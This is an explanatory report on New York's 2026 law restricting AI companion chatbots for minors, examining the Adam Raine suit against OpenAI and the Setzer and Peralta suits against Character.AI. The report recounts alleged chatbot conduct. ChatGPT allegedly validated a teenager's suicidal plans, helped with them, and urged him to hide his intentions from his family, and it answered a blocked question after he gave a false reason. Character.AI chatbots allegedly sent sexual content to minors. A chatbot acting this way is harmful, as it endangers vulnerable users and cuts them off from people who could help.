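# The tragic incidents Governor Hochul cited when she signed New York's AI chatbot law for minors

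## What Hochul said when she signed the law

On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that restricts how artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots may behave with users under 18. She said she did so because there had been "too many tragic incidents". In her written statement, as Newsday and Fortune quoted it, she named none of them. At the signing ceremony, she described the case of a 16-year-old boy in California who had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot, and whose mother had written to her about it. The Next Web reported that she cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family has sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The boy in the letter is very probably Raine, though neither account of her remarks says so explicitly. Her quoted remarks include no other case.

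### The law and the chatbots it covers

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on generative AI models, which compose new text from patterns in the text they were trained on. A companion chatbot simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, gave AI friends and romantic partners as examples when it reported on an earlier New York law. Character.AI and Replika are companion chatbots. ChatGPT is a general assistant, although some people use it for company.

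That distinction matters less in New York because the law's term, "covered AI companion," is broader. It means any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which on its face includes ChatGPT. The law exempts narrowly limited customer-service, research and internal business tools, according to *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026), a report by the local outlet Fingerlakes1.com.

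From January 1, 2027, operators (people or businesses that provide covered AI companions) may not offer New York users any of twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" unless they have used some method of age assurance to establish that the user is an adult. The state attorney general can sue operators that break this rule for up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and other remedies.

So the law leaves chatbots themselves legal for teenagers. It removes certain behavior from them, including encouragement of self-harm and claims to be human.

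### The written statement

There had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been prevented", Hochul said in a news release from her office, "and as New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action". She added that no company should be "peddling chatbots to kids" that encourage self-harm or pose as a child's "friend or more". Yanes (2026) quoted the statement in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, written for the Long Island newspaper Newsday. In the quoted lines, Hochul gave no name, date, place or number for the incidents and did not say whether all of them were deaths.

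The quotation has "prevented" in Newsday but "stopped" in Gioino's (2026) Fortune article, *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*. Yanes attributed the quotation to the news release, while Gioino did not say where it came from, so "prevented" is safer to quote. With either verb, Hochul was claiming that someone could have averted what happened.

Gioino also wrote that Hochul signed the bill on a Tuesday. Yanes gave the day as Wednesday, as did the Associated Press in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Wednesday should be correct, because Hochul spoke of the bill she had "signed today" at the ceremony on Wednesday, October 28. Gioino's article is timestamped 6 a.m. that day. Gioino may have been working from an advance copy of the release, which might also explain the odd verb, but this is a guess.

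The phrase "mom Governor" suited the occasion, since Hochul was signing two bills aimed at parents a week before an election. The second bill dealt with baby monitors that stream sound or video over the internet. News 12's *Hochul signs bills to fight baby monitor hacking, AI chatbot dangers* (2026) quotes her on more than a million monitor feeds that anyone could watch by visiting a website. The state also cited tests by the security firm Rapid7, Gioino reported, in which eight of nine monitors got an F for security and the ninth got a D. The written case for the chatbot law, by contrast, consisted of the unnamed incidents and a survey of how many teenagers use AI companions.

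Hochul's language had hardened over the previous year. New York's first AI companion law, known as Article 47, took effect in November 2025 and requires crisis referrals and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. WSHU reported her saying at the time that young people who turn to AI for friendship "may be increasingly at risk of poor social development and dire outcomes". By October 2026 she was talking about incidents that had already happened, and a reader of the release could fairly ask which ones she meant.

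### The letter from a California mother

*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse's article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the fullest account of the ceremony. LaCasse reported that Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after prolonged engagement with a chatbot. Hochul said that the boy never let his parents know he meant to harm himself, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it", and that the chatbot actively encouraged him. LaCasse did not name the boy, his mother or the chatbot.

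Adam Raine's name comes from The Next Web, a technology news site. Two days after the signing, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with children* that Hochul had cited the case of Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT before he died by suicide. Stanciuc did not say whether Hochul cited the case in the speech, the release or somewhere else, and did not mention a letter.

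The two accounts agree on the boy's age, his state, how he died and the part a chatbot played in the story. The Raines also had a reason to write to Hochul. Stanciuc reported, citing the advocacy group Common Sense Media, that Adam's parents had campaigned for the New York law. When the Assembly passed the bill in June, its sponsor there, Alex Bores, said that lawmakers had to regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

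The claim that Adam's mother wrote the letter is still an inference from matching details, and another family could in principle match them. Stanciuc's sentence also warrants some caution. Gioino mentioned the Raine lawsuit too, but as background, without attributing it to Hochul. A journalist covering this law would think of the case unprompted, so Stanciuc may have named a boy whom Hochul left anonymous, though the identification would most likely still be correct.

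After telling the story, Hochul said in the remarks LaCasse quoted that the law would protect children "from being coached by AI chatbots on how to hurt themselves". She also said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pose as their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends, and that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health.

The first of these promises follows directly from the letter as she described it. Nothing in her account suggests that the boy saw the chatbot as a romantic partner, so in the part about boyfriends and girlfriends she may have been thinking of other cases, or of the bill itself, which bars chatbots from claiming such relationships.

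### Allegations, settlements and court findings

Hochul told the boy's story as fact. But much of what the public has heard about deaths like his comes from lawsuits, and the weight of a statement in a lawsuit can vary greatly depending on how far the case has gone.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and why the law should provide a remedy. Everything in it is an allegation. The plaintiff may have strong evidence, such as saved conversations, but no judge or jury has weighed it yet and the defendant has not answered. Defendants often ask the judge to dismiss the case early on. To decide, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would add up to a valid claim. A refusal to dismiss is therefore not a verdict, though headlines may make it sound like one.

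A settlement is an agreement between the two sides to end the case, commonly for money and on confidential terms. The defendant usually admits nothing, and no court decides what happened. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and painful for everyone, and an outsider cannot tell which from the settlement alone.

A court finding is a decision by a judge or jury that something happened, based on evidence both sides could contest. In a civil case, the usual test is whether it is more likely than not that it happened. A higher court can still overturn the result on appeal.

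At the ceremony, Hochul was passing on a mother's account, and her retelling adds no evidence for it. Gioino, writing on the day of the signing, presented the Raine family's claims about ChatGPT as allegations from their lawsuit. The claims of the eight states that sued OpenAI earlier that month, over harm to children among other things, are also allegations. OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT.

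The statement that a boy died after long use of a chatbot gives the order of events, not the cause of his death. The claim that the chatbot encouraged him is about what it wrote, and the record of the conversations could confirm or refute it. The claim that he would have lived without the chatbot is by far the hardest of the three to prove.

### The survey figures

Coverage of the signing mentioned two surveys alongside the incidents. Gioino reported that the governor's office cited the first, which found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. The figures come from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology and lobbies on it.

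*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) describes how the group got its figures. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,060 U.S. teenagers aged 13 to 17 between April 30 and May 14, 2025. Of these, 719 belonged to a panel that NORC recruits from randomly chosen households, and the other 341 came from a commercial panel without random selection. NORC weighted the combined sample to match the national population of that age. The margin of error is plus or minus 4.2 percentage points.

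The question was "How often do you interact with AI companions?" The 72% includes everyone who didn't answer "never," so a teenager who had tried a companion once counts the same as one who talks to it every night. Daily users made up 13% of the sample.

Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but respondents were told to leave out homework helpers and tools that only answer questions.

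Robb and Mann list as a limitation of the survey that some teenagers may not have kept to that definition and may have counted ordinary chatbot use, such as homework help from ChatGPT, which would push the numbers up. Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week that the figure was so high that he wondered whether teenagers had mixed up companions with general chatbots, though he thought a lot of children were probably using companions even so (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*).

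The same survey asked teenagers how they use or view AI companions. Only 33% of all the teenagers chose any kind of social interaction or relationship, from practicing conversation to romance. Emotional or mental health support drew 12%, friendship 9%, and romantic or flirtatious interaction 8%. The most common answer, at 46%, was that a companion is a tool or program. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to how many teenagers have anything like a relationship with a chatbot, and the 33% is closer.

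Common Sense Media is also an interested party. Its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which released the survey, also announced the group's support for legislation to ban these products for minors, which goes further than New York has. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, then praised the New York law as the strongest of its kind in the country. This doesn't make the count wrong. NORC did the interviewing, and the survey report includes the weaknesses along with the results. But the group also used the headline number to argue for a policy, and the broad definition behind the number suited that argument.

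Yanes cited the second survey in Newsday's report without attributing it to the governor. RAND, a policy research organization, conducted it in November 2025 with 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative youth panel. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (RAND, 2026) reports that 19.2% said they had turned to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Character.AI "for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". In a similar RAND survey a year earlier, the share was 13.1%.

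This question is narrower and closer to what Hochul described. It covers a specific thing a person might do in distress, with any chatbot, so nobody has to decide what counts as a companion. But the sample includes people up to age 21, and the behavior was more common among those aged 18 to 21, whom the New York law does not protect. The figure for minors alone would be below 19.2%.

RAND also found that 63% of those who had sought such advice had told no one about it. The parents in Hochul's story did not know either. Judging by the survey, such secrecy is common among young people who confide in chatbots, most of whom presumably come to no harm.

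For a later report, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who use AI, 37% had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed. This is higher than RAND's figure even though the children were younger, probably because "feelings or personal problems" covers more than asking for help when upset.

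Both surveys cited in coverage of the signing measure use rather than harm. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the journal article behind the RAND figures, assesses how many adolescents seek mental health advice from chatbots, how often they do so, how helpful they find it and whether they tell anyone. Of those who had sought advice, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, although the researchers warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. The Common Sense Media survey comes closest to measuring harm with its finding that 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, most of them only once or twice.

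The figures are relevant to the case for the law. Robb and Mann argue that when use is this widespread, harm to even a small percentage of users would affect a large number of young people. That is correct, but estimating the number requires a rate of harm, which neither survey provides. Individual deaths, however well documented, can't provide that rate either, because they show only that such harm can happen, not how often it does.

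## The death of Adam Raine and the case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student from Orange County, California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to end his life and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has yet decided the case.

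Nearly everything the public knows about Adam's conversations comes from his parents' side, whose lawyers chose which exchanges to quote from his chat history. OpenAI relies on the same history in its defense, so the two sides probably disagree less about the content of the messages than about which ones matter and what effect they had.

### From schoolwork to confidences

Adam was the third of four children. He played basketball, read avidly and was considering a career in medicine, according to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal group that represented the family when the suit began.

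The fullest account of Adam's use of ChatGPT is in Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 26, and Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which replaced it. According to both, he started in September 2024 with homework, asking about geometry, chemistry, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. He also used ChatGPT to look into universities and careers and, in October, to study California's driving rules.

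Late that fall, Adam began writing to ChatGPT about loneliness, anxiety and feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog had died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness to him and offered to talk further. The Raines fault it for not suggesting a mental health professional at that point. Adam also wrote that he loved his family, lived for them and wanted to see how their lives turned out. In December, according to the complaint, he told the chatbot about thoughts of suicide.

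The Raines allege that ChatGPT began discussing methods of suicide with Adam in January 2025. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service. The complaint describes four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4. Adam told ChatGPT about them, and in March he wrote that it was the only one who knew.

His mother found him on April 11, a few hours after his last exchange with the chatbot. His parents later searched his devices and found the conversations. Their lawyers write that without that search, OpenAI's role in his death would have stayed hidden forever.

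The complaint gives two dates for what is evidently the same exchange about Adam's parents. One passage places it five days before his death, and a later one dates it to April 10, the day before. The discrepancy matters little, since a court would look at the logs themselves, but advocates wrote the complaint's narrative, and it should be read with that in mind.

### The seven claims

The original complaint is nearly 40 pages long (Los Angeles Times, 2025). It makes seven claims and demands a jury trial. Two claims are for strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took care. Two more allege that OpenAI was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Each pair includes one claim about ChatGPT's design and one about an alleged failure to warn users of its dangers.

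The fifth claim is under California's unfair competition law. The remaining two are a wrongful death claim, for the family's own loss, and a survival action, which carries on the claim Adam could have brought had he lived. Besides damages, the Raines want a court order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards for minors.

The amended complaint keeps all seven claims. Its main addition is a history of how OpenAI allegedly loosened its rules on self-harm.

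### Adam's family and the alleged secrecy

The Raines allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood their son. When Adam wrote that he was close only to it and to his brother, ChatGPT allegedly suggested that his brother knew only the part of him he chose to show. On March 24, Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice a sign of his latest attempt and that she had said nothing. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's reply deepened his sense that nobody at home could see his pain.

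The most serious exchange of this kind took place on March 27. Adam described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT allegedly advised him not to open up to her for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. This account relies on quoted messages, and the surrounding conversation could change their meaning.

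The complaint also quotes the end of that exchange, in which ChatGPT offered either to help Adam work out who in his life might be safest to talk to or to keep the matter between the two of them. The family's lawyers read this as gatekeeping. OpenAI could fairly cite the first option as weak encouragement to talk to other people.

In a court filing on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

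### Validation, crisis referrals and misuse

Adam was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed it to make users emotionally dependent. They point to its memory for personal details, its imitation of human empathy, its tendency to flatter and agree, and the way it prolonged conversations at any hour. They argue that such a system would affirm whatever a user expressed, including a wish to die. They allege that it responded approvingly to Adam's plans, answered practical questions about them and, shortly before his death, offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

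OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyers concede that it sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" to its answers, and that it met a run of explicitly suicidal messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". In one exchange they quote, it told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. The family objects that the conversation continued after such referrals, at times returning to the subject that had prompted them.

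OpenAI claims more than 100 referrals over seven months of conversations. According to the complaint, the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Even if 100 referrals had each answered a different flagged message, almost three-quarters of the flagged messages would have gone without one. This comparison is rough because OpenAI claims more than 100 referrals, one referral might cover several messages, and the 377 may include some that ChatGPT wrote. The bigger problem is that the referral count doesn't distinguish between hotline numbers attached to refusals and those attached to dangerous answers.

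OpenAI also argued that Adam "misused" ChatGPT and willfully ignored its suggestions to seek help, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, a short report on a site for retail investors.

In one exchange described in the complaint, ChatGPT at first resisted answering a question from Adam and gave him crisis resources, then answered after he offered an innocent reason for asking. OpenAI can present this as a user getting around a safeguard. The Raines allege that ChatGPT had earlier suggested that kind of reason to him, while acknowledging that he might be asking for himself.

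In product liability law, misuse is generally a full defense only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager giving a chatbot a false reason is easy to foresee, so the misuse argument seems unlikely to defeat the case outright. It could still reduce what OpenAI owes, because a California jury may divide responsibility between the parties.

### Whether ChatGPT should have stopped

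In their third main allegation, the Raines say ChatGPT kept talking when it should have ended the conversation or called for help. They allege that it did neither after Adam reported an attempt on March 24 and indicated that he would try again. They also allege that OpenAI's software was assessing the danger all along. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 had a self-harm confidence score above 50%, and 23 scored above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that Adam was 16.

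How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends partly on how confident the software should be before a company acts. OpenAI would have had 23 occasions to act if it required near certainty, and 181 if it required at least 50% confidence. Software can misjudge single messages, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would interrupt many harmless conversations if it reacted to every flag. But dozens of flags on one minor's account are much stronger evidence than one, and if the complaint's figures are correct, a check across the whole account should have caught the pattern.

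In the amended complaint, the Raines blame the failure to stop on OpenAI's written instructions for its models. They allege that when ChatGPT came out in 2022, it refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. The same instructions prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, a combination the family's lawyers call contradictory. On February 12, 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

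The conduct that the Raines describe goes well beyond listening to a distressed person, and OpenAI's own instruction not to enable self-harm would seem to rule it out. There is still a reasonable case for a chatbot to continue such a conversation, because a flat refusal can leave the person feeling turned away, and crisis counselors spend much of their time listening.

The Raines connect the February change to a rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. The timing fits their claim but is weak evidence for it, because by the complaint's account Adam was already in trouble before February 12, and a teenager in a worsening crisis might have written more under any rules. The 2024 change came before he used ChatGPT regularly, so it might explain how the chatbot treated him in general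 but not why things got worse in the spring.

The allegation still matters to the lawsuit. A jury that accepted it would be finding that OpenAI had a safeguard and gave it up, which is harder to excuse than never having thought of one.

### Six times, not twelve

In Fortune's article on the new law, Gioino reported that the Raines' lawsuit accused ChatGPT of bringing up suicide twelve times as often as Adam did. But the amended complaint lists 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, a ratio of just under six to one, which Edelson PC describes as "six times more often".

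Gioino linked the higher figure to a Fortune article from September 2025, so the mistake was probably already a year old. Reading "rate" in a technical sense doesn't make the figure correct. Adam and ChatGPT took turns, so a rate per message should also be around six. ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than a teenager's messages, so a rate per word would probably be lower.

Even the correct figure, 1,275, is easy to misread because it counts every time ChatGPT mentioned suicide, whoever raised the subject. If Adam asked one question about suicide and ChatGPT used the word five times in a long answer, the total would go up by five. Referrals to a suicide prevention line would presumably count as mentions too, so the total may include some of the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defense. The count shows that suicide took up a great deal of space in ChatGPT's replies, but not that the chatbot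 kept introducing the topic, which is how many readers would understand "brought up".

### Causation and the terms of use

OpenAI's central argument is that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. In its filing, Bloomberg Law reported, the company said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors going back several years, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The family's complaint partly supports this, quoting a message in which Adam said his suicidal thoughts began when he was about 11.

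Adam's years of suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but they don't settle the matter. California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and a harm can have more than one such factor. His history may also have made him especially susceptible to a chatbot's replies. The family's best evidence that he would have lived without ChatGPT may be his wish, in late March, for someone to find out and stop him, because it suggests that he had not made up his mind.

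OpenAI has also invoked limits on its liability, according to the Stocktwits report. Companies usually base such limits on the terms of use that people accept when they open an account. OpenAI's terms also support its misuse argument, since they require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. But the terms seem less useful against this family than against an adult customer, because California law generally lets minors cancel contracts, and Adam's parents, who are suing partly for their own loss, presumably never accepted the terms on his behalf.

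### Safeguards since the lawsuit

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). At the end of September 2025, the company introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

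This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that stronger protections for teenagers were impractical, but it doesn't establish whether the version of ChatGPT Adam used was defective.

### Where the case stands in late 2026

A single judge is now handling the Raines' suit along with related cases, which California allows when such cases are pending in different counties. Each family keeps its own claim, but the cases share much of the work before trial. The plaintiffs in seven other suits requested this in November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that of the eight cases in their motion, five concern deaths and two concern minors, including Adam.

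Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on January 30, 2026, and granted it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, covers 12 cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13, probably because the plaintiffs had listed another suit. Murphy left that suit out because he had no sign that they had given proper notice of it.

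OpenAI supported the coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order doesn't give his reasons, but delay may have been one. His case predated the seven others in the petition, and the order put all 12 cases on hold until a trial judge took over. Until then, neither side could file discovery motions or proceed with challenges to the complaints.

Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. In early August 2026 he appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together without undue disagreement, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the number of cases had grown to 33 by December 1.

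A major legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product. The San Francisco Focal reported that OpenAI has argued it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. If Schulman agreed, the Raines could lose the two claims that don't require them to prove carelessness, though their negligence claims could continue. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice, and that a bad design choice is a product defect. A ruling on this question would not decide what ChatGPT did to Adam.

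OpenAI's liability was still undecided on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. There is no public sign of a trial date, verdict or settlement in the Raine case, although judges often set dates in orders that the press doesn't cover.

### Hochul's account compared with the lawsuit

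If the boy in the letter Hochul described was Adam, her account can be compared with both sides of the case. She first said that he never let his parents know he meant to harm himself. This largely matches the complaint, in which Adam wrote that only ChatGPT knew of his attempts. But in the complaint he also talked to his mother about his mental health, tried to make her notice an injury and wanted someone to find out. So he kept his plans from his parents, but with more hesitation than Hochul's account conveys. The defense OpenAI has made public doesn't contradict her on this point.

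Both sides agree that Adam talked to ChatGPT about suicide. OpenAI's defense relies on those conversations, citing what he told ChatGPT and how often it told him to get help.

Of Hochul's statements, the disputed one is that the chatbot actively encouraged him. The Raines make the same accusation, and their lawyers use the word "encouragement". In the exchanges they quote, ChatGPT never tells Adam outright to end his life. Their case rests on its approval, its practical help and its alleged advice against letting anyone find out. Many people would call that active encouragement from a person, and the March 27 exchange is the complaint's strongest support for the phrase. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and cites its referrals, which Hochul did not mention in her quoted remarks.

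Hochul's promise to protect children from being "coached" by chatbots also echoes the complaint's claim that ChatGPT became a suicide coach. The resemblance is unsurprising if Maria Raine wrote the letter, because she is one of the plaintiffs.

### The parents' advocacy outside New York

Matthew Raine testified on September 16, 2025, before a U.S. Senate Judiciary subcommittee examining harm from AI chatbots. He and his wife had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier, and the company had not yet filed the defense that became public in November.

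They have also pushed for chatbot rules in California, their home state. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026) reported on that effort on August 26, 2026, exactly a year after the lawsuit began, under a headline that quoted the words "There needs to be guardrails". Their support for the New York bill, which Stanciuc reported, is part of the same effort.

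The campaign and the lawsuit share an aim, since the Raines are also asking the court to order safeguards for minors. To win in court, they must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death, and OpenAI has his full chat history and a strong incentive to dispute their reading of it. The political route is less demanding because a legislature can act on the risk to other children without deciding what caused Adam's death.

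## The other deaths that supporters of the bill cited

In news reports of the signing, Hochul does not name Sewell Setzer III, Juliana Peralta or Sam Nelson, three young people whose families sued chatbot companies after their deaths. The Associated Press report mentions no individual case, and Gioino mentioned only Adam Raine's. Hochul's phrase "too many tragic incidents" could include any of these deaths, but none of her quoted remarks refers to them specifically.

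Supporters of the bill had already told legislators about these deaths. In May 2026 Common Sense Media issued a fact sheet for legislators and their staff, *Advanced AI Chatbots Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*. The group wrote that chatbots had "resulted in real-world harm to kids" and referred readers to the stories of "Sewell, Adam, Juliana, and Sam", without giving surnames.

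That wording presents the cause of the harm as established. At the time, two of the four families had agreed to settle and the other two had not reached trial, so no court had found that a chatbot caused any of the deaths. The office of Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's state Senate sponsor, had been a little more careful in February, when her committee passed the bill. The office's press release cited the recent settlements over minors' use of chatbots "in seemingly dangerous, and in some instances fatal, ways" (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, 2026).

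### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who lived in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots modeled on celebrities and fictional characters or create their own. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google in federal court in Florida.

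According to the complaint, as summarized in the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Sewell started using the app in April, ten months before his death. Garcia alleged that the conversations were sexually explicit and that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him to kill himself. At one point he told the chatbot he was having suicidal thoughts. Over those months he withdrew from school and sports, slept too little and was diagnosed with mood disorders.

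Garcia blamed the app for this decline. A defense lawyer could have cited the same diagnosis as a separate cause of his death, but the case never reached trial, so no jury decided between the two explanations.

The Markup (2025) reported that Character.AI denied Garcia's charges. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by Egypt Independent that the company's controls "aren't perfect" but were constantly improving, and that teenagers used such platforms in very positive ways.

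The suit included Google, though it never owned Character.AI. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on conversational AI at Google and left in 2021, after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built. In August 2024 Google hired them back and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, as Nolan (2026) recounted in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The families' lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility for the harm because the technology began there. Google responded that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models.

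Garcia testified to the U.S. Senate in September 2025, at the same hearing as Matthew Raine. Her complaints extended beyond the messages her son received. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Hochul voiced a similar worry at the signing about chatbots keeping information on minors' mental health.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

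In January 2025 the defendants asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case, mainly on free speech grounds. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech, and a court acts as the government when it orders someone to pay damages for speech. Character Technologies cited earlier suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference," according to Courthouse News.

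Character.AI relied on its users' rights as well as its own. It argued that people have a right to receive speech, and that a damages award forcing it to change its chatbots could deprive millions of users of conversations they wanted to have.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", Cheddar reported. The users' right helps the company only if that output is speech. Conway found that the defendants had not adequately explained why the output should count as speech, Futurism reported.

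The difficulty is that nobody at Character.AI wrote the messages Sewell read. A songwriter chooses each line and means something by it, but no person sees a language model's reply before the user does. Still, people built and trained the model, and users read its replies as ordinary sentences with ordinary meanings. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, took the second view in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) and called the ruling misguided. The free speech group FIRE complained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway had performed "only a cursory analysis" of a defense that had protected other media for decades.

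FIRE's complaint has some force, since much of the case depended on the question and Judge Conway dealt with it briefly. But she did not hold that chatbot output can never be speech, and *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), the Associated Press's account of the ruling, rightly added "at least for now". Conway could have returned to the question once the two sides had produced evidence about how the chatbots work. Even if the company had won on speech, that might not have ended the case, because a claim that an app fails to check its users' ages, for example, doesn't depend on the content of any message.

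Conway granted part of the defendants' motion but denied most of it. She also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged role in developing Character.AI. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) describes the claims that survived the free speech defense as tort claims (claims for wrongful harm). Garcia still had to prove them.

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately, and the parties settled before the court issued a final judgment that could be appealed. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts are free to reject. The question still matters for New York because a company could raise the same objection to a state law that restricts what chatbots may write.

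### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta of Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on November 8, 2023, at age 13. Her death was the earliest of the four, but her parents, Cynthia Montoya and Wil Peralta, did not sue until September 2025. They filed in federal court in Colorado against the same defendants Garcia had sued.

Montoya and Peralta said they had carefully monitored their daughter's life online and never heard of Character.AI. When Montoya saw her texting, she assumed it was with friends. After Juliana's death, the police searched her phone and found the app open to a "romantic" conversation, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). The parents said chatbots had sent her sexually explicit content, and Montoya said Juliana had never started the sexual conversations.

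Juliana confided mostly in a chatbot called Hero, based on a video game character. Reporters from the CBS program *60 Minutes* read more than 300 pages of their conversations. Juliana first talked about trouble among friends and difficult classes, and went on to tell Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. The reporters' account is better evidence than the complaint alone because they worked from the conversations and had no stake in the lawsuit, although the family presumably supplied the pages.

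The family's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) alleged that the chatbots manipulated Juliana, isolated her from family and friends, and "failed to intervene or offer resources for help". Her parents told CBS that the chatbots had failed to respond adequately, which could also describe a chatbot that mentioned a crisis line and then continued the conversation. The difference matters because OpenAI emphasized such referrals in its defense in the Raine case.

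In either version, the main accusation is neglect of a child who kept saying she was in danger, along with sending her sexual content that no 13-year-old should have received. At the signing, Hochul described a chatbot that actively encouraged a boy, which resembles Sewell's case more than Juliana's.

Character.AI declined to give CBS an interview. A spokesperson expressed sympathy for the families and said the company had "always prioritized safety for all users".

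### The settlements of January 2026

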